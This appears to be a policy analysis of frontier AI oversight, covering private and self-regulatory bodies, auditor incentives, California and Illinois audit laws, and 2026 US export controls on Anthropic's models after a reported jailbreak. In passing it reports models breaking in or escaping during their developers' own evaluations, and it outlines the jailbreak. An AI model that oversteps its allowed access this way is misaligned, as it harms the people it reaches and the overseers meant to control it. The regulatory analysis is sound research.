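The aim is to attract investment in regulatory methods. Companies spend billions on making AI more capable, and in Hadfield and Clark's view public agencies are not set up to take the financial risks of inventing tools to keep up. A private regulator that found a cheaper way to detect dangerous behaviour would win clients. It could also sell the service in several countries, each of which would set the outcomes it required and decide whether to license the regulator.

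Their example for frontier models is red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The government would announce a date by which developers must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. A panel of experts would license companies whose methods gave high confidence that a model could not help terrorists make biological weapons. At first the panel would have to judge what "high confidence" meant, and more specific criteria would follow as it gained experience.

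In Hadfield and Clark's scheme, the licensed regulators are supposed to compete on cost and convenience but not on strictness, since all must achieve the government's outcomes. This works only if the government can tell when one of them falls short. It can do that by counting frequent harms such as road accidents, but the scheme is weakest for the rare catastrophes that frontier laws are mainly about. AI-assisted biological attacks are too rare to show whether a regulator is failing, so the panel would be judging tests and paperwork, and a lenient regulator could look as successful as a strict one for years.

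The small number of developers causes another problem. Suppose a private regulator has *n* clients that pay equal fees, and one of them threatens to leave unless it softens a test. If it refuses, it loses one fee. If it gives in, it keeps them all unless the government finds out and revokes its licence, in which case it loses everything. Looking only at a year's income, it will refuse when the chance of being found out, *p*, satisfies

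**p ≥ 1 ÷ n**

With ten clients, a 10 percent chance is enough. But if ten developers were split evenly among five competing regulators, each regulator would have two clients and the necessary chance would rise to 50 percent, so more competition would make regulators less independent. Hadfield and Clark recognise that a market with two or three developers could not support enough regulators, and suggest limits on market share and rules that make switching easy. Easy switching seems to have a drawback too, because it makes a client's threat to leave more believable.

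Hadfield and Clark's main safeguard is government supervision of the regulators. An agency would watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies, and could suspend, revoke or attach conditions to their licences. The regulators would also have a reason to report a competitor that cheated. The agency would still need money and technical staff of its own. Hadfield and Clark give two warnings from other industries. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies were protected from liability for their mistakes and had no formal government oversight. The US aviation regulator let Boeing certify much of its own work on the 737 MAX and lacked the funds to supervise it properly. Government inspectors had repeatedly reported this lack of funds before two of the aircraft crashed.

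### Oversight in exchange for legal protection

Ball's April 2025 proposal borrows the idea of competing private regulators but makes joining one voluntary. A government commission would license private bodies that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry. A developer that joined one would have to meet its safety and security standards and undergo an annual audit. In return, people harmed by someone else's misuse of the developer's model could not sue the developer for damages under tort law, which covers negligence and similar wrongs.

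The protection would not apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the private body could withdraw it from a developer that ignored the standards. It also would not cover the developer's own use of a model. Pensioners defrauded by a criminal using a certified model could not normally sue the developer, but they could if the model escaped during an internal test and defrauded them by itself. The protection would therefore probably not have covered the break-ins that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models committed during the companies' own evaluations in 2026.

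Ball compares AI to the telephone network. Fraud victims cannot sue the phone company, because no firm could pay for everything people do with such a general technology. He also fears that juries without expertise would set the first safety standards, one unusual case at a time, and that a single bad ruling could delay American developers by months. Tort law is wasteful too, since only about half of the money goes to victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent under the federal vaccine injury scheme. But that scheme replaces the lawsuit with a payment, while Ball's proposal removes the lawsuit against the developer and leaves the victim only a claim against the person who misused the model, who may be penniless or impossible to find.

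A developer would join if it expected to save more on lawsuits than it would spend on audits and extra safeguards. If judges seldom hold developers responsible for what users do, the protection is worth little and careless developers can stay out. After joining, a developer loses part of its financial reason to do more than the private body requires, so a weak standard would do more damage than it would under ordinary negligence law.

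Ball's safeguard against a race to the bottom is collective punishment. Suppose two developers choose the most lenient body, and one of them causes a disaster that proper checks would have prevented. The commission can revoke the body's licence, and both developers lose their protection. Each therefore has a reason to avoid a body known to be lax. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument, intended only for serious misconduct. It may be too blunt if most of the industry has joined the same body, because revocation would expose all those developers to lawsuits at once. The commission might then hesitate, like Ayres and Braithwaite's broadcasting regulator whose only sanction was to shut down the station. Suspensions and conditions of the kind Hadfield and Clark propose would give the commission measures it could use more often.

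To keep the private bodies independent, Ball suggests making their staff sell any shares they own in AI companies, keeping recent industry employees off their boards, and capping the proportion of staff who come from the industry. He does not propose changing who pays them.

### Who pays the auditor

The best evidence on that comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator and published it in 2013. They randomly put about half of 473 plants under new rules, in which the regulator assigned auditors at random, a central fund paid them a fixed fee, and a separate team repeated some of their measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned more for accurate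 readings. The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors working under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the worst polluters improved. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported honestly only under the new one, so their behaviour depended on the incentives rather than on their skill or character.

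The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't separate the effect of who paid the auditors from the effect of the repeat measurements. It also took place where false reporting was routine. Outside evaluators of frontier developers have reputations to protect and often work for non-profits, which may make them harder to influence than Gujarati auditors competing on price.

Competition among inspectors can weaken inspections even in a rich country. Victor Manuel Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel (2013) examined about 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State, where drivers choose the garage that tests their car. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars, and customers were more likely to leave a garage that had failed them. The study was not an experiment, but its findings match what critics of regulatory markets would predict.

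Inspecting auditors seems to improve their work, even when their clients still pay them. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of firms listed in the United States. Some foreign governments refused to let its inspectors in. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) found that auditors in countries that allowed inspections were more likely to warn that a client might not survive, and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, than auditors in countries that did not.

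This favours spot checks for AI. A government institute could rerun a random sample of a private evaluator's tests on the same version of the model, which is easier than remeasuring a chimney's emissions after they have changed. Repeating an audit of procedures would be harder, because staff who have already answered the questions know what to expect.

### What California and Illinois enacted

California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. The idea behind one of them, SB 813, was close to Ball's. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his proposal, as the source of the bill. In an early draft, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have approved private organisations for three years at a time to certify AI models. If someone sued a certified developer over injury or property damage,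 the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Ball had described such a presumption as a softer alternative to full protection.

Legislators removed that exchange. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to work out by 1 January 2028 how it will designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. It must also write procedures for suspending or removing an organisation for reasons such as misleading reports or poor cybersecurity. Designated organisations will report every year on their methods and any relevant funding changes.

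Under SB 813, no developer has to hire a state-approved auditor, and the state does not endorse the models these auditors assess. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer can show the jury a good audit, but the jury may still decide that the developer was careless. The bill therefore gives auditors a title but no authority over anyone, and it gives developers a much weaker reason to use them than Ball had in mind.

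The assessed company may pay its auditor at market rates as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This stops a developer from paying a bonus for a clean report, but it does not solve the Gujarat problem, because an auditor can still expect to lose next year's contract after an unfavorable report.

The companion law, AB 1405, deals with auditors more generally. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the same agency must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or carry out a "covered" audit. SB 813 defines a covered audit as an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. An earlier version, described in a California State Assembly committee analysis, would also have counted assessments against an advanced safety standard. Registered auditors must sign and date a statement that they followed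 the law's rules, and may not retaliate against whistleblowers on their own staff. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

The rules on independence became looser. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The enacted version bars them from seeking or accepting one while they are taking part in the audit, and generally bans interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their judgement. An auditor could therefore apply for a job at a developer within days of finishing its audit, unless the agency treats the hope of being hired as a conflict of interest. Enforcement will also need money. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) gives the agency's estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for running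 an earlier version of the scheme.

Illinois has created demand for outside audits before supply, the reverse of California's approach. SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo an outside audit every year from 1 January 2028. California's agency is due to finish its criteria for verification organisations on the same day, and California's register does not have to open until a year later. The first Illinois audits may therefore come too early to benefit from either.

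The audits should raise the chance of detecting violations, though they cannot make a weak framework stronger. In the earlier example of a company that saves $50 million by skipping tests, an auditor who asks for the results will notice that there are none. The fines are too small to deter such a company, so the discovery would matter mainly for its reputation and any later lawsuit.

### Evaluators inside the companies

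A yearly audit reviews decisions the company has already made. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed that developers admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. He committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals did, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the commitment. It is unclear how far either company has carried this out. The accord both companies signed later that month requires them to work with an external auditor or evaluator, but does not require the evaluator to be embedded.

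Embedding evaluators in companies could solve several of the problems above. An embedded evaluator could examine models that the company uses only internally, see each new version as it appears, and learn about skipped tests directly from the staff responsible. The value to the public depends on who selects and pays the evaluator, which systems and meetings the evaluator has access to, and whether the evaluator can publish a finding or take it to the government without the company's consent. Companies control these terms unless a law sets them.

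American regulators have long stationed examiners at the largest banks. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to review its supervision. His report described examiners who deferred to the banks and were afraid to speak up, and quoted one employee who had seen colleagues captured within weeks of starting. An AI evaluator working on site at a developer's invitation would have less protection than those examiners, who worked for a public authority with legal powers. It would therefore be even more important to rotate evaluators regularly and let them report directly to a body like CAISI or UK AISI.

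## Who decides whether a frontier model is released

In the United States, the developer normally decides whether to release a model, even if an evaluator finds that it is dangerous. No federal statute requires the developer to ask permission first. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began limiting who could use their most capable models, and the Trump administration began intervening in those decisions with powers that Congress had not designed for AI.

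### The companies' own gates

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. The model had found thousands of zero-days (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A criminal with the same tool could have exploited such flaws before anyone repaired them, so Anthropic gave access only through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that would use the model to find and fix flaws. Participants included Amazon, Microsoft, Google and groups that maintain widely used software. The programme began with roughly 50 organisations and grew to 200 after an expansion announced on 2 June, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*.

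The stated purpose was defensive security work, and the early membership suggests that Anthropic gave priority to organisations whose software many others depend on. Fixing that software also protects people who cannot use the model, since a repaired browser is safer for everyone who uses it. But an organisation that Anthropic left out had no right to an explanation or an appeal, even if a competitor was in the programme. Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so outsiders cannot rule out that business ties played a part.

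OpenAI's scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 and relies more on identity checks. Individuals can verify their identity, and companies can apply on behalf of their security teams. These checks make misuse easier to trace but cannot establish what a verified person intends to do.

Critics say the companies are performing a public function without public accountability. Deciding which banks, hospitals and governments can strengthen their defences first resembles rationing a scarce medicine, which public bodies usually do under published rules. This is the democratic deficit that Hadfield and Clark described. The companies can answer that no public body was ready to make the choice in April, and that selling the model to everyone would have been worse. OpenAI accepts the principle behind the criticism. According to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies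 to voluntarily submit models*, OpenAI argued in a June paper that democratic governments, not individual companies, should make decisions about AI safety.

It is unclear how much officials influenced the first choice of Glasswing members. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes ten weeks of close work with the White House, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and national security agencies. That work would have begun in late April. By the end of June, Anthropic was coordinating with the government on which further partners could have access.

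### Four interventions by the government

Between June and October 2026, the administration intervened four times, and only one of these interventions was a legal order to a company.

| Intervention | Legal basis | Reasons published | Appeal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order on covered frontier models, 2 June | The president's authority over federal agencies | General aims, in the order | Nothing to appeal, since companies need not take part | Agencies had 60 days to design the scheme |
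| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Export Control Reform Act, on a disputed reading | None in the letter | No procedure in the letter, and limited review in court | Lifted on 30 June, with a right to reimpose them |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, 26 June | None cited, because it was a request | Security concerns, in general terms | None | Public release on 9 July |
| Super Intelligence Force, October | The president's authority over federal agencies | General aims | Nothing to appeal, since it has no known power over companies | Report due in early 2027 |

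### The voluntary scheme

The executive order of 2 June followed months of argument inside the administration. An early draft would have made government review mandatory, and a later one, which Trump declined to sign in May, would have given agencies 90 days with each model. The final version gives them up to 30 days and makes the scheme voluntary.

A developer that takes part submits its model for evaluation. Agencies test the model's cyber abilities against a classified benchmark, and a model above the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The National Security Agency, which conducts electronic spying and protects government networks, sets the threshold in consultation with other officials. The government has its period of access to a covered model before the developer gives the model to other "trusted partners", and it can help choose those partners.

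The order states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the government gains no power to approve or block a launch. But the order lacks features a licensing law would normally have. Its threshold is classified, which makes it hard for developers to plan for, and Mondaq points out that the order contains no criteria for selecting trusted partners. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned that officials could use this role against companies in conflict with the administration.

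Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had already joined OpenAI and Anthropic in letting the government, through CAISI, test models before release. The larger change was that the government would now have a say in who could use a model first.

### Eighteen days without Fable

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against misuse, was for the general public. Mythos 5, which had fewer, was for a few Glasswing partners. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter forbidding it to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

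The ban applied to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the problem. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The letter did not explain why the models were dangerous. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that officials had given only verbal evidence of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic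 had refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model.

Anthropic called the flaws minor and the jailbreak narrow. It later reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. These included Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

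The government has published no technical case against this. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks, and he named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic's comparison does not address any evidence officials may have had beyond the Amazon report. On the public evidence, though, the jailbreak gave attackers little they could not already get elsewhere.

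### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department can privately notify a company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular export. Officials have often used these "is informed" letters to stop sales of chip technology to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of the Anthropic directive unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national. One of the regulations Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users from a limited set of countries, such as Russia and China. He also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

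The legal difficulty is that Fable users never receive the model's weights. They send questions to Anthropic's computers and get answers back. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country counts as an export to that person's home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule under which potential access alone does not count as a release. The department had also treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls.

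Two main arguments support the government's position. The first is that a foreign laboratory could ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation, so access might in time amount to a transfer of technology. The second is that the answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyber weapon. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal framework plausible on its face, but he was writing the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The Harvard essay, written with access to the letter's text, describes the legal backing as novel and uncertain. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover it.

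A court might never settle the question. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law usually used to challenge arbitrary agency decisions. Challengers can still argue that officials exceeded their statutory powers or violated the Constitution. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, a week before the controls ended. Four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what criteria he had used, whether he had followed the required notice process, and why similar models remained unrestricted.

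### How the controls ended

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved American organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his finding that the talks had "yielded significant progress". He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also refused more harmless requests from programmers. Anthropic also reported that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and thought them extremely strong. If CAISI did think the old safeguards were extremely strong, the case for a worldwide ban looks even weaker.

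Anthropic promised the government early access to future models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for joint research. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick did not define what would count as a breach, and that Anthropic has no guarantee of notice, a hearing or an appeal.

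This changed what "voluntary" meant in the executive order. Previously, a developer that stayed out of the scheme faced no penalty, so *F* was zero in the compliance condition. After June, it risked suddenly losing a product's worldwide sales. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Kahn (2026), in *Decision on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*, had already concluded that the United States had a licensing regime it did not want to admit to.

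### GPT-5.6 and approval by request

OpenAI introduced its next model family on the same day that Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5. It said it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and that it had shared their names with officials. The request affected who could use the models and when. OpenAI had also strengthened the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three versions, but did not say that officials had asked for this.

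*Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) relays a report that Sam Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna* (The Indian Express) reports that OpenAI executives described a looser process, in which they sent officials a list and received feedback. Neither article gives any criteria for approval. The limits also covered Terra, a cheaper version that OpenAI said performed about as well as GPT-5.5. Because GPT-5.5 was already on sale, holding back Terra would have kept little capability from attackers.

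OpenAI complied but objected to making the arrangement permanent, because it kept good tools from users and defenders. Quartz (2026) reports that public release began on 9 July, after the administration approved it. Because OpenAI had technically agreed to a request, a court had no decision to review. The same difficulty arises when officials press platforms to remove posts.

### The October task force

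On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The vice chairs include Andrew Ferguson, whose FTC is investigating several AI companies. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the group has 120 days to advise the president on AI risks, standards for advanced models and the effects of excessive regulation. Under its charter, the group will reportedly consider whether the law should require laboratories to report security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards.

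Trump did not say what powers the group would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*. The group can coordinate agencies and propose legislation, but there is no sign that it can approve or block a model. Clayton has said he expects oversight to develop through discussion, and cited the risk models that the financial industry developed with its regulators. He also said that the risk of the United States not being first was high. An official who holds that view may be reluctant to delay an American release, so the group could weaken the government's influence over release decisions. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the initiative had no durable strategy authorised by Congress.

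### What a release law could look like

Two of the companies have proposed that release decisions be governed by statute. Days before Lutnick's letter, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for an agency modelled on aviation regulation. Rozenshtein quotes his view that government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model if outside assessment finds unacceptable risks. Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

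In its June paper, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI asks Congress to require CAISI to test the most powerful models before release. It also proposes independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. Critics object that CAISI could not block a release. Customers and investors could still react to a bad result if CAISI published it. But if the developer went ahead anyway, officials who wanted to stop the release would have to rely on export controls or private pressure. OpenAI's proposal would give the government better evidence for its decisions but would not make those decisions fairer.

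Amodei's design deals with that problem, but the comparison with aviation has limits. Regulators certify a new airliner against detailed standards, many of them written after crashes, and the process takes years. Nobody has comparable standards for frontier models, and a model may be out of date within months. The more useful part of aviation law may be its emergency procedure. The Federal Aviation Administration can suspend a certificate immediately if it finds an emergency. The holder can then appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, which must decide within 60 days, and after that to a court. Under a similar rule, Lutnick could have acted just as quickly in June, but he would have had to defend his evidence before someone outside his department.

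A release law must also specify what happens when the agency does nothing. If developers need approval, an overworked agency holds up every model it hasn't reviewed, but those models can be released if the law requires the agency to object by a deadline. American merger law takes the second approach. Companies planning a large merger must usually notify the government and wait 30 days, and officials who want to stop the deal have to persuade a court. The executive order's 30-day window could work the same way if Congress made it compulsory.

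The Decoder suspects that OpenAI's proposal reflects business interests as well as real concern about safety. A mandatory review costs a small developer proportionally more than a large one, and it could keep cheap Chinese models out of the American market. Applying the law only to highly capable models would reduce both risks.

### How dangerous is too dangerous

Any gatekeeper needs a test for when to block a release. The dispute over Fable 5 was largely about whether to judge the model's dangers in isolation or against what attackers could already do. On the second view, a block is worthwhile when

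**H₁ − H₀ > D**

where *H₁* is the expected harm if the developer releases the model, *H₀* is the expected harm if attackers have to use other tools, and *D* is the cost of the delay to everyone who would have used the model well.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers using a new model would do $500 million of damage a month, and that a month's delay costs honest users $100 million. If attackers could do $450 million of damage with existing models, a month's block prevents only $50 million of damage and is not worth it. If they could do only $100 million with existing models, the block prevents $400 million and is clearly worth it. Anthropic argued, in effect, that Fable 5's jailbreak fit the first case.

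The company has since begun drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others can discover it. Shared criteria would have given Lutnick and Anthropic something specific to argue about. But the companies drafting the scale also sell the models, and they would benefit if it rated most jailbreaks as minor.

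A more basic weakness of comparing each model with the last one is that small increases add up. If every new model adds $50 million a month to the damage attackers can do, each will pass the test in the example, but after eight such releases monthly damage will have risen by $400 million. A regulator could instead compare new models with those available on a fixed date, but it would then block models that add almost nothing to the current danger. It may be better to review the cumulative change every year or so and tighten the safeguards for all developers at once.

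### Discretion and rules

The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman have criticised regulation by presidential pressure, and the June episodes illustrate the problem. A company that depends on officials' goodwill for its next release has reason to please them on other matters. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation the company was fighting in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the export controls proved that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. The government reportedly had no plans to control other companies' models with similar cyber abilities.

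Officials sent OpenAI a request rather than an order, although OpenAI said Sol was slightly better at coding than Mythos 5. The difference does not prove favouritism, because OpenAI had not yet released its models and officials could ask it to wait, whereas Fable 5 was already in wide use and, according to Sacks, Anthropic had refused to withdraw it. But without published criteria, nobody outside the talks can judge whether officials had good reason to treat the companies differently. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

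Discretion has advantages when the dangers are new. Lutnick acted three days after the launch, while CISA has spent more than four years on its incident-reporting rule. A fixed list of forbidden capabilities would probably miss the next dangerous one. Officials could also lift the Fable controls as soon as they were satisfied, without amending a regulation.

These advantages mostly concern the first few days of an emergency. They don't explain why officials could not publish at least an outline of their reasons in the following weeks. A time limit like the 90 days on the TSA's emergency pipeline directives, or perhaps a shorter one, would suit AI. The government could stop a release immediately, but would have to justify the block by a deadline or lift it. Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation meant more national security. Even so, clear limits could make the power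 more useful, because developers would be more willing to report problems if they knew what officials would do with the information.

### Models that no gate can stop

A rule that applies only at release does not cover a developer's internal use of a model. Such a rule would have come too late for the break-ins during OpenAI's and Anthropic's own evaluations, so a law would need to cover internal use as well.

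Open-weight models are harder to control because a developer cannot switch off a model once it has published the weights. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours because every copy ran on computers that it controlled or could cut off. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist, as with goods that officials can track by serial number. American export rules also generally exempt software that its makers have already published widely, so a developer that publishes its weights may have a stronger claim to exemption than one that keeps control of them.

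The American government could require domestic developers to pass a review before publishing weights, but it cannot impose that on a laboratory in China. It could forbid American cloud companies to host an unapproved foreign model, and the EU can order a model off its market. These measures would stop law-abiding businesses from using the model, but not criminals who had downloaded a copy. A review requirement that applies mainly to American companies could also send foreign customers to Chinese models, which The Decoder describes as not far behind and much cheaper. Losing Fable 5 without warning gave those customers another reason to look for a supplier whose service Washington could not cut off.

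Delay can still be useful if someone uses the time, which was the reasoning behind Project Glasswing. Suppose openly published models will match a restricted model after six months, and defenders with early access can fix a tenth of the remaining flaws each month. They will have fixed about 47 percent (1 − 0.9⁶) by the time everyone has the same ability. If the open models catch up after two months, they will have fixed only 19 percent. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a government restricting access should care as much about how many defenders get access, and how quickly they work, as about whom it excludes. Delay is less useful against biological weapons, because vaccines or better screening of DNA orders take longer to arrange than software fixes.

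## Industry self-regulators under government supervision

After the export controls of June 2026, AI executives wanted a gatekeeper with published rules and predictable procedures. Many backed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a private, industry-funded body that makes and enforces binding rules for its members under the supervision of a government regulator, which for FINRA is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Other industries have tried self-regulation without some of FINRA's features, and their records help show which features an AI version would need.

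### How FINRA works

Congress authorised self-regulatory bodies for brokers in 1938. FINRA took its present form in 2007, when the securities dealers' association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public must belong to it. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's, according to *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026). The money comes from industry fees, so FINRA does not need Congress to fund it each year and can pay more than government salaries.

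FINRA writes rules on matters such as how brokers treat customers, supervise staff and keep records. A substantial new rule needs the SEC's approval after public comment. The SEC normally has 45 days to decide but can extend this to 240. Minor changes take effect at once, and the SEC then has 60 days to suspend them. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules on its own initiative. FINRA's board must have more members from outside the industry than from inside it.

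FINRA examiners visit most firms every one to four years, depending on risk. Firms have to hand over their records and answer questions, and FINRA can ban a person from the industry for refusing. FINRA can take a violation to a panel, which usually consists of a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry. The panel can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and an expelled firm can no longer do business with the public. In 2021 the trading app Robinhood agreed to pay a $57 million fine and about $12.6 million to customers, FINRA's largest penalty up to then. A firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

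The system has failed badly at times. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz studied 100 heavily traded stocks on the Nasdaq market and noticed that dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of them. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. The dealers' association owned the market and policed it, but outsiders found the pattern. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the association had neglected its duties, and made it separate regulation from running the market and give the public more seats on its board.

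Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru (2019) used FINRA's public register to follow about 1.2 million financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. Around 7 percent had a record of misconduct, and a third of those were repeat offenders. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 percent of those who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year. The study shows that compulsory membership and a power to expel still leave many known offenders at work, though it cannot show whether a government agency would have done better. The researchers could measure this because FINRA publishes the records.

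### Codes without sanctions

The American chemical industry tried self-regulation without most of FINRA's powers. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's main trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1988, with codes on matters such as pollution, plant safety and transport. Members had to commit to the codes, but they assessed their own progress, and the association did not expel any of them for falling short.

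Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) tested the programme with data on roughly 3,600 plants from 1987 to 1996. They used the toxic emissions that plants had to report by law, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same industry. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox suggested that a company could benefit from the programme's good name without doing the work it required. In terms of the compliance condition, membership protected a company's reputation whether or not it complied.

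Later research found a similar result for pollution but a much better one for accidents. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) estimated that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent relative to comparable plants outside the programme. In a companion study, they estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69 percent. An explosion can wreck the company's own plant and kill its workers, while neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution. The results fit the pattern Braithwaite described, in which companies police what costs them money. An AI self-regulator with similar rules might be better at preventing the theft of model weights, which hurts the developer, than at preventing misuse that hurts outsiders.

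Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010) studied when companies keep promises to regulate themselves. They looked at American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to finding and reporting their own violations in return for lower penalties. Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. They were less likely to follow through if they had poor compliance records, or if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions.

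The result about threats conflicts less with the enforcement pyramid than it seems, because the pyramid also keeps most threats in the background. A company that knows inspectors are active may take its own rules seriously, while one that signs up to escape a particular penalty may stop caring once the danger passes. The study was not an experiment, and managers who volunteered without a threat may have been more committed from the start. Even so, Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could not replace ordinary enforcement. Their finding about companies with poor compliance is a reason not to rely on an industry body to reform its worst member.

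### The nuclear operators' institute

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the most admired industry body, has no formal power to fine anyone. American nuclear operators founded it in 1979, months after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and all of them belong to it. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies' plants spends roughly two weeks at each plant, watches people work, and grades the plant from 1 to 5. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but chief executives learn one another's at a private annual meeting. A bad grade can also raise a plant's insurance premium.

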